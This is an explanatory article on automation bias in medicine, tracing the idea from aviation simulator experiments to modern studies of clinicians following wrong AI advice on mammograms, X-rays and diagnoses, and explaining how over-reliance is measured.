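# Automation bias and the "third wheel" effect when AI enters clinical decisions

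## What automation bias is and how it came into medicine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. It became a medical problem when clinicians began to use decision-support systems, which are software that gives advice on a particular patient, such as a risk score, a finding on an image or a suggested diagnosis. The same software can also disturb the conversation between doctor and patient, a problem that three psychologists named the "third wheel" effect in 2020.

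An invented consultation illustrates both effects. A 58-year-old woman tells her doctor that for two weeks she has felt a tightness in her chest when she climbs stairs, which passes when she sits down. The doctor suspects angina, pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart, and plans to refer her to a cardiologist. Then the practice software analyses her notes and heart tracing and reports a low cardiac risk and probable muscular pain. The doctor drops the referral, although nothing in the patient's story has changed. She has also said that she is frightened because her brother's last illness began like this, and the doctor, busy fitting her answers to the fields on the screen, has typed "family history: yes". When she asks whether the doctor or the computer made the decision, the doctor hesitates.

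The dropped referral is an example of automation bias. The fear reduced to a "yes" and the awkward pause illustrate the third wheel effect, a proposed effect in which an AI adviser disturbs shared decisions through delay, lost meaning and unclear roles.

Researchers divide the mistakes caused by automation bias into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a system, as this doctor did. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the doctor might have prescribed a painkiller that clashes with the patient's blood thinner, without checking, because no alert appeared. Definitions of commission error vary slightly, which affects what experimenters count. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) reserves the term for clinicians who follow wrong advice while holding information that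 contradicts it. The older definition from aviation research also covers people who never looked for such information.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that is assumed to work. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that it is a particular danger with highly reliable systems, since clinicians who rarely encounter errors may stop looking for them. Complacency and omission errors are hard to distinguish in practice, because a missed problem may be only a lapse of attention. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, therefore treated commission errors as the clearer sign of automation bias.

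However, a doctor swayed by a screen isn't always showing automation bias. The cause may be anchoring, the pull of a first number or suggestion on a later judgment, whatever its source. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) lists anchoring among the characteristic errors of doctors who work without software. If a colleague's passing "probably muscular" would have swayed the doctor just as much, the error didn't happen because the advice came from a machine.

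Automation bias also differs from reasonable trust. Suppose a system is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a doctor alone in 85. A doctor who cannot tell the system's mistakes from its successes does best to follow it every time, and will then be wrong in five cases out of 100 without being biased. The doctor is biased only if they had the means to notice the mistake (here, pain that comes with effort and stops with rest) and did not use them, or gave them too little weight.

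### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. By the 1990s, flight computers were plotting routes, detecting faults and flying the aircraft for much of each journey. The industry had introduced them largely to reduce human error. The psychologists Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that the computers would prevent some errors but cause others.

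Their central experiment tested whether people with an automated aid watch less carefully than people without one. Skitka gives the full design in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone, and pressed another when their aircraft passed a marker on a map. The gauges and the map produced 100 events in all. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response, and the other half had only the gauges and the map. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

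The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map, and students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six, or 65%. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six wrong instructions, and only one student obeyed none. The two results are not quite equivalent as evidence, because only the omission rate could be compared with a control group. Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow.

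The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students, because the aid was usually right and its prompts helped. The aid was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave, but the students' average guess was about 82%. They followed it even though they expected it to fail almost one time in five and had a gauge on the same screen that was always correct. Psychologists have offered several explanations for this behavior, including saved effort and a sense of shared responsibility.

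In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared people flying alone with two-person crews and found no difference in omission or commission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect, and neither did training students that they must verify. Training that described the two errors and explained how to avoid them lowered commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary instructions, but did not change omission errors.

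Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that professional pilots in a more realistic simulator behaved much like the students at a desktop. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays close to those of a Boeing 747-400, and during the flight the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

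In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that in their own simulator work with airline technology, pilots who described their decisions afterwards tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared. Making pilots formally accountable for their performance changed little. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only in a later look at the data, and it may reflect the kind of pilot who feels accountable in the first place.

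Skitka had already named medical diagnosis among the fields that were becoming automated. In the aviation experiments, the students had gauges that were always right, so following the aid against them was clearly a mistake. A doctor's evidence is less reliable. The patient's account, the examination and the heart tracing can all mislead, so a doctor who sets them aside for the software's advice may be making a mistake or a reasonable bet. The aviation experiments established that people will neglect even a perfect check, but medical researchers still had to find out how far clinicians neglect imperfect ones.

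### The 2012 review

Researchers came to study automation bias slowly, and often by accident. Kate Goddard, a doctoral student in health informatics at City University London, published a systematic review in 2012 with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. A longer version is a chapter of Goddard's thesis. From 13,821 papers, Goddard kept 74, about thirty of them from healthcare and nearly as many from aviation. Only four were similar enough to pool their results.

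In three of the four studies, participants read electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, either with a computer's wrong interpretation attached or with none. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated and handwritten orders for children's drug infusions. Overall, people in the computer groups made the wrong decision 231 times out of 427 (54%), compared with 172 out of 407 (42%) in the control groups. In the pooled analysis, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

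The 26% is a relative increase, equal to about 12 extra wrong decisions per hundred on cases that people without the computer got wrong 42 times in a hundred. It applies only to cases where the advice was wrong, so it doesn't measure how often a system in ordinary use would mislead people. The infusion study differs from the others because it compared two ways of writing an order and gave the nurses no advice, but it supplied only 13% of the weight, and the ECG studies found an effect in the same direction. One ECG study shows how such errors could affect patients. Of the 56 trainee doctors who saw a wrong computer reading, 17 recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 who saw the same tracing without the reading.

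Goddard found another measure in four more studies, which recorded people's answers before and after they consulted a system. In 6% to 11% of cases, a correct answer became incorrect after the person saw the advice, which is called a negative consultation. Gains outweighed these losses in a study by Friedman and colleagues of programs that suggest diagnoses, where 12% of cases went from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. The highest rate of negative consultations, 11%, came from McKibbon's study of doctors who looked up answers in electronic sources of their own choosing, which is quite different from being given an answer by a machine. None of the four studies had a control group for these switches, so some of them may have had other causes.

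This was thin evidence for an effect that people already discussed as a known hazard. Goddard acknowledged that few researchers had deliberately tested how inaccurate advice affects clinicians' decisions. Most had come upon the effect while studying something else. They rarely stated how reliable their system was, though reliability presumably affects how much people depend on it. Four studies were also too few to check whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished. Studies of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images had mixed results, and some researchers who had looked for automation bias there reported none. At least one entry in the review is doubtful. It lists no commission errors for a 1997 pilot study by Mosier's group, which is hard to reconcile with the engine fires if, as seems likely, both come from the same simulator work.

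The review is now dated, because its medical evidence came from ECG printouts, early diagnostic programs and the image-marking software of the 1990s and 2000s, and much better experiments have followed. Even so, after reviewing work published since 2015, Sánchez judged in October 2026 that the evidence of harm from relying on AI still came from single studies or studies with limited designs, and did not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

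### The systems now in use

Image readers developed directly from that older software. They mark possible cancers on mammograms or growths in the live video of a colonoscopy, and the clinician decides what to do about each mark. As with the students' cockpit aid, the average effect can be good. In a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez describes, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Even with a good average, radiologists could still show automation bias in the cases where the software is wrong.

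Risk-scoring software runs in the background, using a patient's record to estimate the likelihood of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It raises an alert when the estimate passes a set level. The obvious danger is an omission error, because staff may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. When outside researchers tested one sepsis model already used in hospitals, it had an area under the curve of 0.63. This measure is the probability that a patient with the condition receives a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

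A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in fluent prose. Unlike with an ECG printout, a doctor can describe a case to it in ordinary words, ask for possible diagnoses and press it for reasons. An LLM can therefore give an argument for a wrong answer.

Tools that listen to the consultation and draft the note need not advise on diagnosis, but they still move the doctor from decision-maker to reviewer of the AI's output, as AHRQ describes it. Signing a draft that contains a symptom the patient never mentioned is much like a commission error, and failing to notice that a complaint is missing is much like an omission error. AHRQ also suggests, based on general research on memory, that doctors may remember less about patients whose notes they did not write.

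Most American doctors now use at least one of these tools. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the 1,692 physicians who responded in January and February reported at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which applications their practice offered. Participation was voluntary and the answers were self-reported, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

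Within that total, use varied widely by task. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% two years earlier, and 28% used it for visit notes, charts or billing codes. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024. This is closer to the information searches McKibbon studied than to the ECG readings behind the 26% figure.

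## How over-reliance is measured

To show that a doctor relied too heavily on software, a researcher needs to know what the doctor would have decided without it. Researchers usually have the doctor judge a case alone, see the advice, and then give a final answer. They call this sequential use, as opposed to concurrent use, where the advice appears with the case. The first judgment, the advice and the final judgment can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes.

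| First judgment | Advice | Final judgment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance: a negative consultation |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The doctor correctly resisted the advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected the doctor |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance: the doctor rejected good advice |
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement on the right answer |
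| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both wrong, perhaps in different ways |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The doctor dropped a right answer that the advice supported |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The doctor found the right answer despite the advice |

Most of the information about reliance comes from the first four rows, where only the doctor or only the software is right at the start. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when the first judgment and the advice agree. A doctor who already thinks the pain is muscular, and then reads "probable muscular pain", will give the same answer whether or not the advice had any influence. In the row with three wrongs, a doctor may start with one wrong diagnosis and switch to a different wrong one that the software suggested. That doctor has followed bad advice, but a count of right and wrong answers doesn't change.

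Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing sets of names for these outcomes. Switching from a wrong answer to the software's right one, for example, is called "appropriate reliance" in one set, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. Two papers that both report over-reliance may therefore have counted different things. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested lay people or crowd workers, so researchers have tried these measures mostly on people who aren't experts in the task.

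### The main rates

An invented example shows how the rates differ. A doctor judges 100 cases, and the advice is wrong in 20 of them. The doctor is right at first in 16 of those 20, but switches to the wrong advice in eight of the 16. In the other four, the doctor makes the same mistake as the software at first and keeps to it. The advice is right in the other 80 cases. The doctor is right at first in 68 of these and stays right. In the other 12, the doctor is wrong at first, accepts the correction in eight and rejects it in four.

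| Measure | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative consultation rate | Right answers that became wrong after wrong advice, divided by all cases | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Rate of following wrong advice | Final answers that match wrong advice, divided by cases with wrong advice | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Rate of rejecting right advice | Final answers that differ from right advice, divided by cases with right advice | 4 of 80 (5%) |
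| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept against wrong advice, divided by all right answers that met wrong advice | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong answers corrected by right advice, divided by all wrong answers that met right advice | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice, divided by all initial disagreements | 16 of 28 (57%) |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the last three measures. The switch fraction is the least useful for detecting over-reliance because it counts switches to right and wrong answers alike.

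The choice of denominator can make the same behavior look mild or alarming. The eight negative consultations are 8% of all cases, 40% of the cases with wrong advice, and 50% of the cases in which the doctor was right at first and the advice was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 7% for pathology as a share of all assisted judgments, the denominator that gives the lowest figure. A share of all cases also depends on how often the software is wrong. If the software's errors halved and the doctor's behavior stayed the same, the negative consultation rate would halve too.

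Asking doctors for an answer both before and after they see the software's advice has its own drawbacks. A doctor who has just committed to an answer may treat advice differently from one who sees it at the outset, as often happens in a clinic. Researchers also need a comparison group that reviews each case twice without advice, which the before-and-after studies in Goddard's review lacked. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) still defends the practice, because a person's unaided judgment provides a benchmark for how well person and software could do together.

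### Weight of advice

Many medical judgments are numbers, such as the chance that a patient has heart disease, and a doctor can move part of the way towards a number. Researchers measure this movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

Suppose the doctor puts the patient's chance of angina at 60%, the software puts it at 20%, and the doctor settles on 30%. The doctor has moved 30 of the 40 points toward the software's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The weight is negative if the doctor moves away from the advice, and above 1 if the doctor overshoots it. It is undefined when the first judgment and the advice are the same. Researchers often reset values outside the range to 0 or 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn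 that this can distort the average.

The formula doesn't include the true answer, so a high weight shows that the software influenced the doctor but not whether that led to an error. The ideal weight depends on how accurate each of them is. If they are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight is 0.5, halfway between their estimates. If the doctor's estimates typically miss by 10 points and the software's by 5, the best weight is 0.8 (the doctor's squared error, 100, divided by the sum of the two squared errors, 125). People generally move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice, but in one study that Rosbach and colleagues cite, family doctors estimating cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way. Whether that was too far depends on how accurate the AI was.

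### How accurate an aid has to be

An aid can cause new errors and still be worth having, as the students' cockpit aid was. A simple formula gives the point at which its benefits and harms balance. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the advice is right. Let *g* be the number of percentage points that right advice adds to the doctor's accuracy, and *h* the number that wrong advice takes away. The aid raises overall accuracy when

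*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *h*

which is the same as *p* > *h* ÷ (*g* + *h*).

In the invented example, right advice corrected eight of 80 cases, so *g* is 10. Wrong advice spoiled eight of 20, so *h* is 40. The aid therefore has to be right more than 80% of the time to improve the doctor's results. It was right 80% of the time, and the doctor finished with 84 correct answers, as before. With the same *g* and *h*, an aid that was right in 90% of cases would add five points, and one that was right in 70% would take away five.

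The loss is often larger than the gain because good doctors have little room to improve. A doctor who is right in 85% of cases can gain at most 15 points from good advice but can lose up to 85 from bad advice. A loss of about 40 points is realistic, since very experienced radiologists lost 37 in a mammography experiment that Sánchez describes. Other studies have found much smaller losses. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants gained 13.4 points when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong, so the gains would offset the losses if the AI were right in 26% of cases. The students among them gained 13.0 and lost 9.6, so for them the AI would have to be right in 42% of cases.

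These percentages apply only to the people and cases in each study. Experiments often include far more wrong advice than a real product would give, so a drop in overall accuracy in an experiment doesn't mean that the product would do harm in a clinic. A hospital can replace the experimental *p* in the formula with the accuracy it measures on its own patients. But the formula treats all errors as equally serious, and a missed heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary referral. A hospital would need to weight *g* and *h* by the harm involved before basing any decision on the result.

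In line with AHRQ's warning about complacency, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so *h* may rise along with *p*. In the example, if the aid improved from 80% to 90%, *h* would have to rise from 40 to 90 points to cancel the benefit. It cannot exceed 80, because the doctor is right without help in only 80% of the cases the aid gets wrong. Greater accuracy can therefore make the aid's remaining errors harder to catch while still reducing the doctor's total errors.

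### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

In the invented example, the doctor's final answer matched the wrong advice 12 times, but four of those mistakes were the doctor's own. A researcher who saw only the final answers would count all 12 as over-reliance. Doctors and software often make mistakes on the same cases, because an unusual presentation can mislead both.

One way to separate the two kinds of error is to generate the advice in every case but show it in only some. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) did this with 13 family doctors in Madrid. Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations, 260 in all, with virtual patients played by an LLM. The cases were drawn from a set of 40 deliberately difficult ones. A separate AI assistant listened to each consultation and suggested diagnoses,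 questions and examinations. The doctor could see these suggestions in 140 consultations chosen at random, but not in the other 120.

The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it. In 29 of those 51 (57%), the doctor's first-listed diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. Not all of these matches can be counted as over-reliance, because doctors also matched 19 of 47 wrong suggestions (40%) when the suggestions were hidden. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway, which leaves about eight that seeing the suggestion might explain.

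After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, Cusacovich and colleagues found that the odds of matching a wrong suggestion were 2.08 times as high when doctors could see it. The 95% confidence interval was 0.89 to 5.19, so the results are compatible with both no increase in the odds and a fivefold increase.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the assistant had only the conversation to work from, so its suggestions depended partly on what the doctor asked. If a doctor never asked whether the pain came on with effort, both doctor and assistant would lack that clue, which may be one reason they made the same mistakes. A visible assistant could also prompt new questions, and the answers could change its next suggestion. Random assignment determined which consultations had a visible assistant, but the display may have affected which of them ended with a wrong suggestion. The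 groups of 51 and 47 may therefore differ in more than whether the assistant was visible.

The evidence that the assistant helped is stronger. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment, the correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the first-listed diagnosis, the gain was 9.2 points and could have been due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer, averaging 364 seconds instead of 329.

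The published counts also allow an estimate of the break-even point for the first-listed diagnosis. When the assistant was right, doctors who could see it were right in 73 of 89 consultations, compared with 47 of 73 for those who could not, a gain of about 18 percentage points. When it was wrong, doctors who could see it were right in 6 of 51, compared with 14 of 47 for the others, a loss of about 18 points. The assistant would therefore have to be right just over half the time to break even, and it was right in 62% of all the consultations. These estimates are rough because there were so few cases.

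The benefit may be smaller in practice. Doctors in the study could not look anything up, with or without the assistant, whereas family doctors can normally check a guideline or ask a colleague. The cases were also unusually hard, and in the easiest quarter, doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant, although this result was exploratory. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, supplied the license and is among the authors' listed affiliations. But the three family doctors who marked the diagnoses did not know which consultations had used the assistant, and the data and code are public.

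In a preprint of the paper submitted in June 2026, Cusacovich and colleagues reported an odds ratio for over-reliance of 1.94, with an interval from 1.11 to 3.41, and an accuracy gain of about 15 points. That interval excludes 1, the value for no effect. By September the odds ratio was slightly higher, but its interval had widened to include 1. The statistically significant finding in the preprint is therefore no longer in the published paper, which matters for anyone quoting the earlier version.

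### Stated trust and actual behavior

Asking clinicians how far they trust a system is much easier than reconstructing what they would have done without it. But their answers are a poor substitute for watching what they do, as the airline pilots' questionnaires showed. Raees and Papangelis note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured both trust and behavior. They recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. Each participant read 21 short vignettes, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed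 and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether the recommendation was right and won or lost ten points accordingly.

On average, participants rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than right ones after adjustment for other factors, so they noticed some difference. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). The first wrong recommendation came after four right ones. Average trust fell to about 3.5, below the midpoint of the scale, yet 28 of the 68 participants accepted that recommendation.

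Trust and behavior moved in the same direction, since participants accepted about 84% of right recommendations and only 50% of wrong ones. But the trust scores alone would not have shown how often participants accepted wrong recommendations. The averages also can't show whether the people who accepted a wrong recommendation were the ones who doubted it.

The 50% also does not measure automation bias. Nobody judged the vignettes without advice, so some participants may have accepted a wrong diagnosis because they would have made it themselves. Most were nurses, who do not ordinarily make all primary care diagnoses independently. The pilot's rate of rejecting correct advice is uncertain. Participants rejected 112 of 680 correct recommendations (16%), but that count includes 26 cases in which participants with a 45-second limit had no recorded answer. Without those cases, the rate is 13%.

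### What the measures miss

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that the field pays too much attention to reliance, and that the usual measures (trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task) often fail to show whether a tool is useful to clinicians. Most experiments ask a clinician to accept or reject a recommendation, but real decisions are rarely so simple. In earlier research by Sivaraman's group, intensive care clinicians sometimes followed one part of a treatment recommendation and ignored another, which a table of right and wrong answers can't show.

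The AI's task may also be only a small part of the clinician's. Suppose the doctor in the opening consultation accepts the software's "probable muscular pain" but also orders an exercise test and asks the patient to come back in a week. An experiment that records only the diagnosis would count this as over-reliance, although the test might still reveal the angina. Timing can also differ, and a warning that seems helpful in an experiment may be useless in a hospital if it appears after the doctor has placed the order. Clinicians sometimes use a tool in ways its designers never planned, such as showing its explanation to a patient or justifying a decision to colleagues.

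These are good reasons to interpret reliance rates carefully, particularly for LLMs, whose answers may be partly right, but weaker reasons to stop measuring reliance. Sivaraman and colleagues don't propose stopping. They want experiments to resemble clinical work more closely, for example by having radiologists write their diagnosis in their own words instead of accepting or rejecting one.

Clinicians' own opinions of a tool can't replace these measures, because people can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. The doctors in the Madrid simulation gave the assistant 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.46 for satisfaction. They may well have been right that it was useful, but only the comparison with hidden suggestions indicated how often it might have misled them. The simulation also met some of the objections, since doctors talked to a patient and named their own diagnoses. But it ended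 before they could order laboratory tests or scans, so it could not show how many of the wrong diagnoses a later result would have corrected.

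## What clinicians do when the advice is wrong

Clinicians regularly follow mistakes that researchers plant in the advice, but how often varies widely. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists misrated four in five of the mammograms that the software got wrong. In another, dermatologists switched from a correct answer to a wrong suggestion about one time in seven. Much of this range comes from how researchers set up the test.

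### Wrong suggestions about images

The mammogram figure comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what looked like a new AI system. The system appeared to load each image, evaluate it and produce a heatmap, but the researchers had chosen its suggestions themselves. For each mammogram, the radiologists chose a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested category was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

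Experience made little difference when the software's suggestion was right. The 11 inexperienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time, the 11 moderately experienced readers 81.3%, and the five very experienced readers 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the software to a higher, more worrying category than the mammogram deserved, an error that could bring healthy women back for needless tests.

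In the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch called it surprising that the software had misled even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in practice. That group had only five people, so the 45.5% figure is imprecise.

The radiologists read every mammogram with a suggestion attached, so nobody knows how often they would have chosen the right category without one. In the break-even formula, the very experienced readers' drop of 37 points is *g* + *h*, the help from right suggestions plus the harm from wrong ones. The harm alone is smaller than 37 points unless the right suggestions gave no help. A wrong category is also not the same as a wrong diagnosis, and some of these errors would have mattered much more to a patient than others.

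Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast by experience in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, using written records instead of images. Their software underlined behavior typical of autism in a child's notes and proposed a diagnosis. When the proposal was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time, and clinicians who had finished their training were right 67% of the time. But the study had only 21 participants, each with two assisted cases. The percentages work out to none of four decisions and four of six, so a single correct decision by a trainee would have raised the 0% to 25%.

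Dratsch's radiologists believed that a machine was advising them. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) had already tested whether that belief makes a difference. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine at US and Canadian hospitals reviewed eight chest X-rays with short case histories. Each case came with a list of findings and a diagnosis written by human experts, and each participant received wrong advice on two of the eight cases. Some participants read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the rest read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as performing on a par with experts in the field.

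Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and for the other physicians the difference was about 38 points. The labeled source of the advice did not significantly affect accuracy in either group, though a modest effect remains possible among the other physicians (p = 0.08). Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI but followed it just as often, so here too stated trust was a poor guide to behavior.

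Each physician was given two wrong diagnoses, and Gaube and colleagues also sorted the physicians by how many they caught. Among the radiologists, 28% missed both errors and 28% caught both. Among the other physicians, 42% missed both and 17% caught both. If every radiologist had had an even chance of catching each error, about a quarter would have missed both and a quarter would have caught both, which is close to what happened. Showing that some doctors are consistently more susceptible than others would take a much longer series of cases with wrong advice.

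The scoring in this experiment may understate the harm, because when the advice was wrong, the researchers counted any physician who disagreed with it as correct, even if the physician's own answer was also wrong. On the other hand, some participants may have taken less care than they would with a patient, since they expected to spend only 10 to 15 minutes on all eight cases in return for a place in a raffle.

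Neither of these imaging experiments measured how well the doctors did without advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan included that baseline in a 2023 experiment, which AuntMinnieEurope describes in *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Several hundred clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states read vignettes, which included chest X-rays, about patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged two vignettes without AI predictions. In others they saw predictions from either a standard AI model or one the researchers had deliberately biased, and some clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction.

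The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. The standard model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% with explanations. The biased model lowered it to 61.7%, or 63.9% with explanations. The difference between those last two figures could have been due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that an AI model could be systematically biased according to a patient's demographics.

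The break-even formula gives a meaningful answer when there is an unaided baseline. If we approximate by treating the standard predictions as right and the biased ones as wrong, the gain *g* is 2.9 points and the loss *h* is 11.3. A model without explanations would have to be right about 80% of the time to be worth having. With explanations the figure is about 67%, but it depends partly on the difference that was not statistically significant.

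In an experiment by Küper (2025), reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions with support from an AI. When their own answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. They also kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right, changing only 139 of 1,384 (10%). The AI raised their average accuracy by about one percentage point.

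These dermatologists showed little over-reliance on the AI, mainly because they relied on it little at all. They followed it very slightly more when it was right than when it was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study, also of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. The matching number suggests that these may be the same participants, in which case the result should not count as separate evidence.

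### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

All of these experiments tested what happens when a system gives a wrong answer. Breast screening is a good setting for studying omission errors, because the software marks suspicious areas and a radiologist may treat an unmarked image as clear.

In 2004, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues examined how incorrect output from computer-aided detection (CAD), the image-marking software of that period, affected readers' decisions in breast screening. In 2013, they asked how to distinguish mammography decisions that a computer had helped from those it had hindered.

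*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008) used real screening films from 1996, with 315 cancers and 861 normal cases. The CAD software placed at least one mark in 64% of all cases. Readers using CAD were more likely to recall a woman for further tests if the software had marked her mammogram, whether or not she had cancer. On the normal films, larger marks were also associated with more recalls. This does not prove that the marks influenced the readers, because the software and the reader may both have reacted to the same suspicious-looking tissue.

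Laboratory experiments offer better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers decide where the marks go. *The message matters* (2024) summarises a series of them. People missed fewer cancers than they did unaided when CAD marked the cancer correctly, but more when it failed to mark the cancer or marked the wrong place. Wrong marks also led to more false alarms.

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) describes two ways a person can miss an unmarked cancer. The marks may draw attention to one part of the image, so the person never properly searches the rest, or the person may find the lump but judge it harmless. In one of the paper's experiments, a wrong mark made people more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass, but other experiments from the same laboratory did not always show this.

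In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking cameras to study ten readers from England's national breast screening programme as they worked with a commercial AI product. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then read the same cases with it six weeks later. The AI had correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers and missed 14. It had also placed false marks on 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

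On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on fewer points per second (0.44 with AI, 0.47 without). The drop in sensitivity is the clearest measurement of an omission error in the imaging studies, because the same people read the same cases with and without AI, and a real product had made the mistakes.

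With false marks, by contrast, readers did better than they did without AI, correctly clearing 39% of the cases instead of 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged something on it without AI, but only two did with the marks. The low scores may have reassured them, in which case the false marks were partly good advice.

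Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, interprets the contrast as a sign that radiologists are sensibly skeptical of the AI's marks but too easily reassured when there are none. However, readers may simply have become less willing to recall anyone the second time, which would also lead them to catch fewer cancers and clear more healthy women. The experiment cannot rule this out because every reader worked without AI first and with it second, and no comparison group read the cases twice without AI. The readers also had little experience with such software, and the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in ordinary screening.

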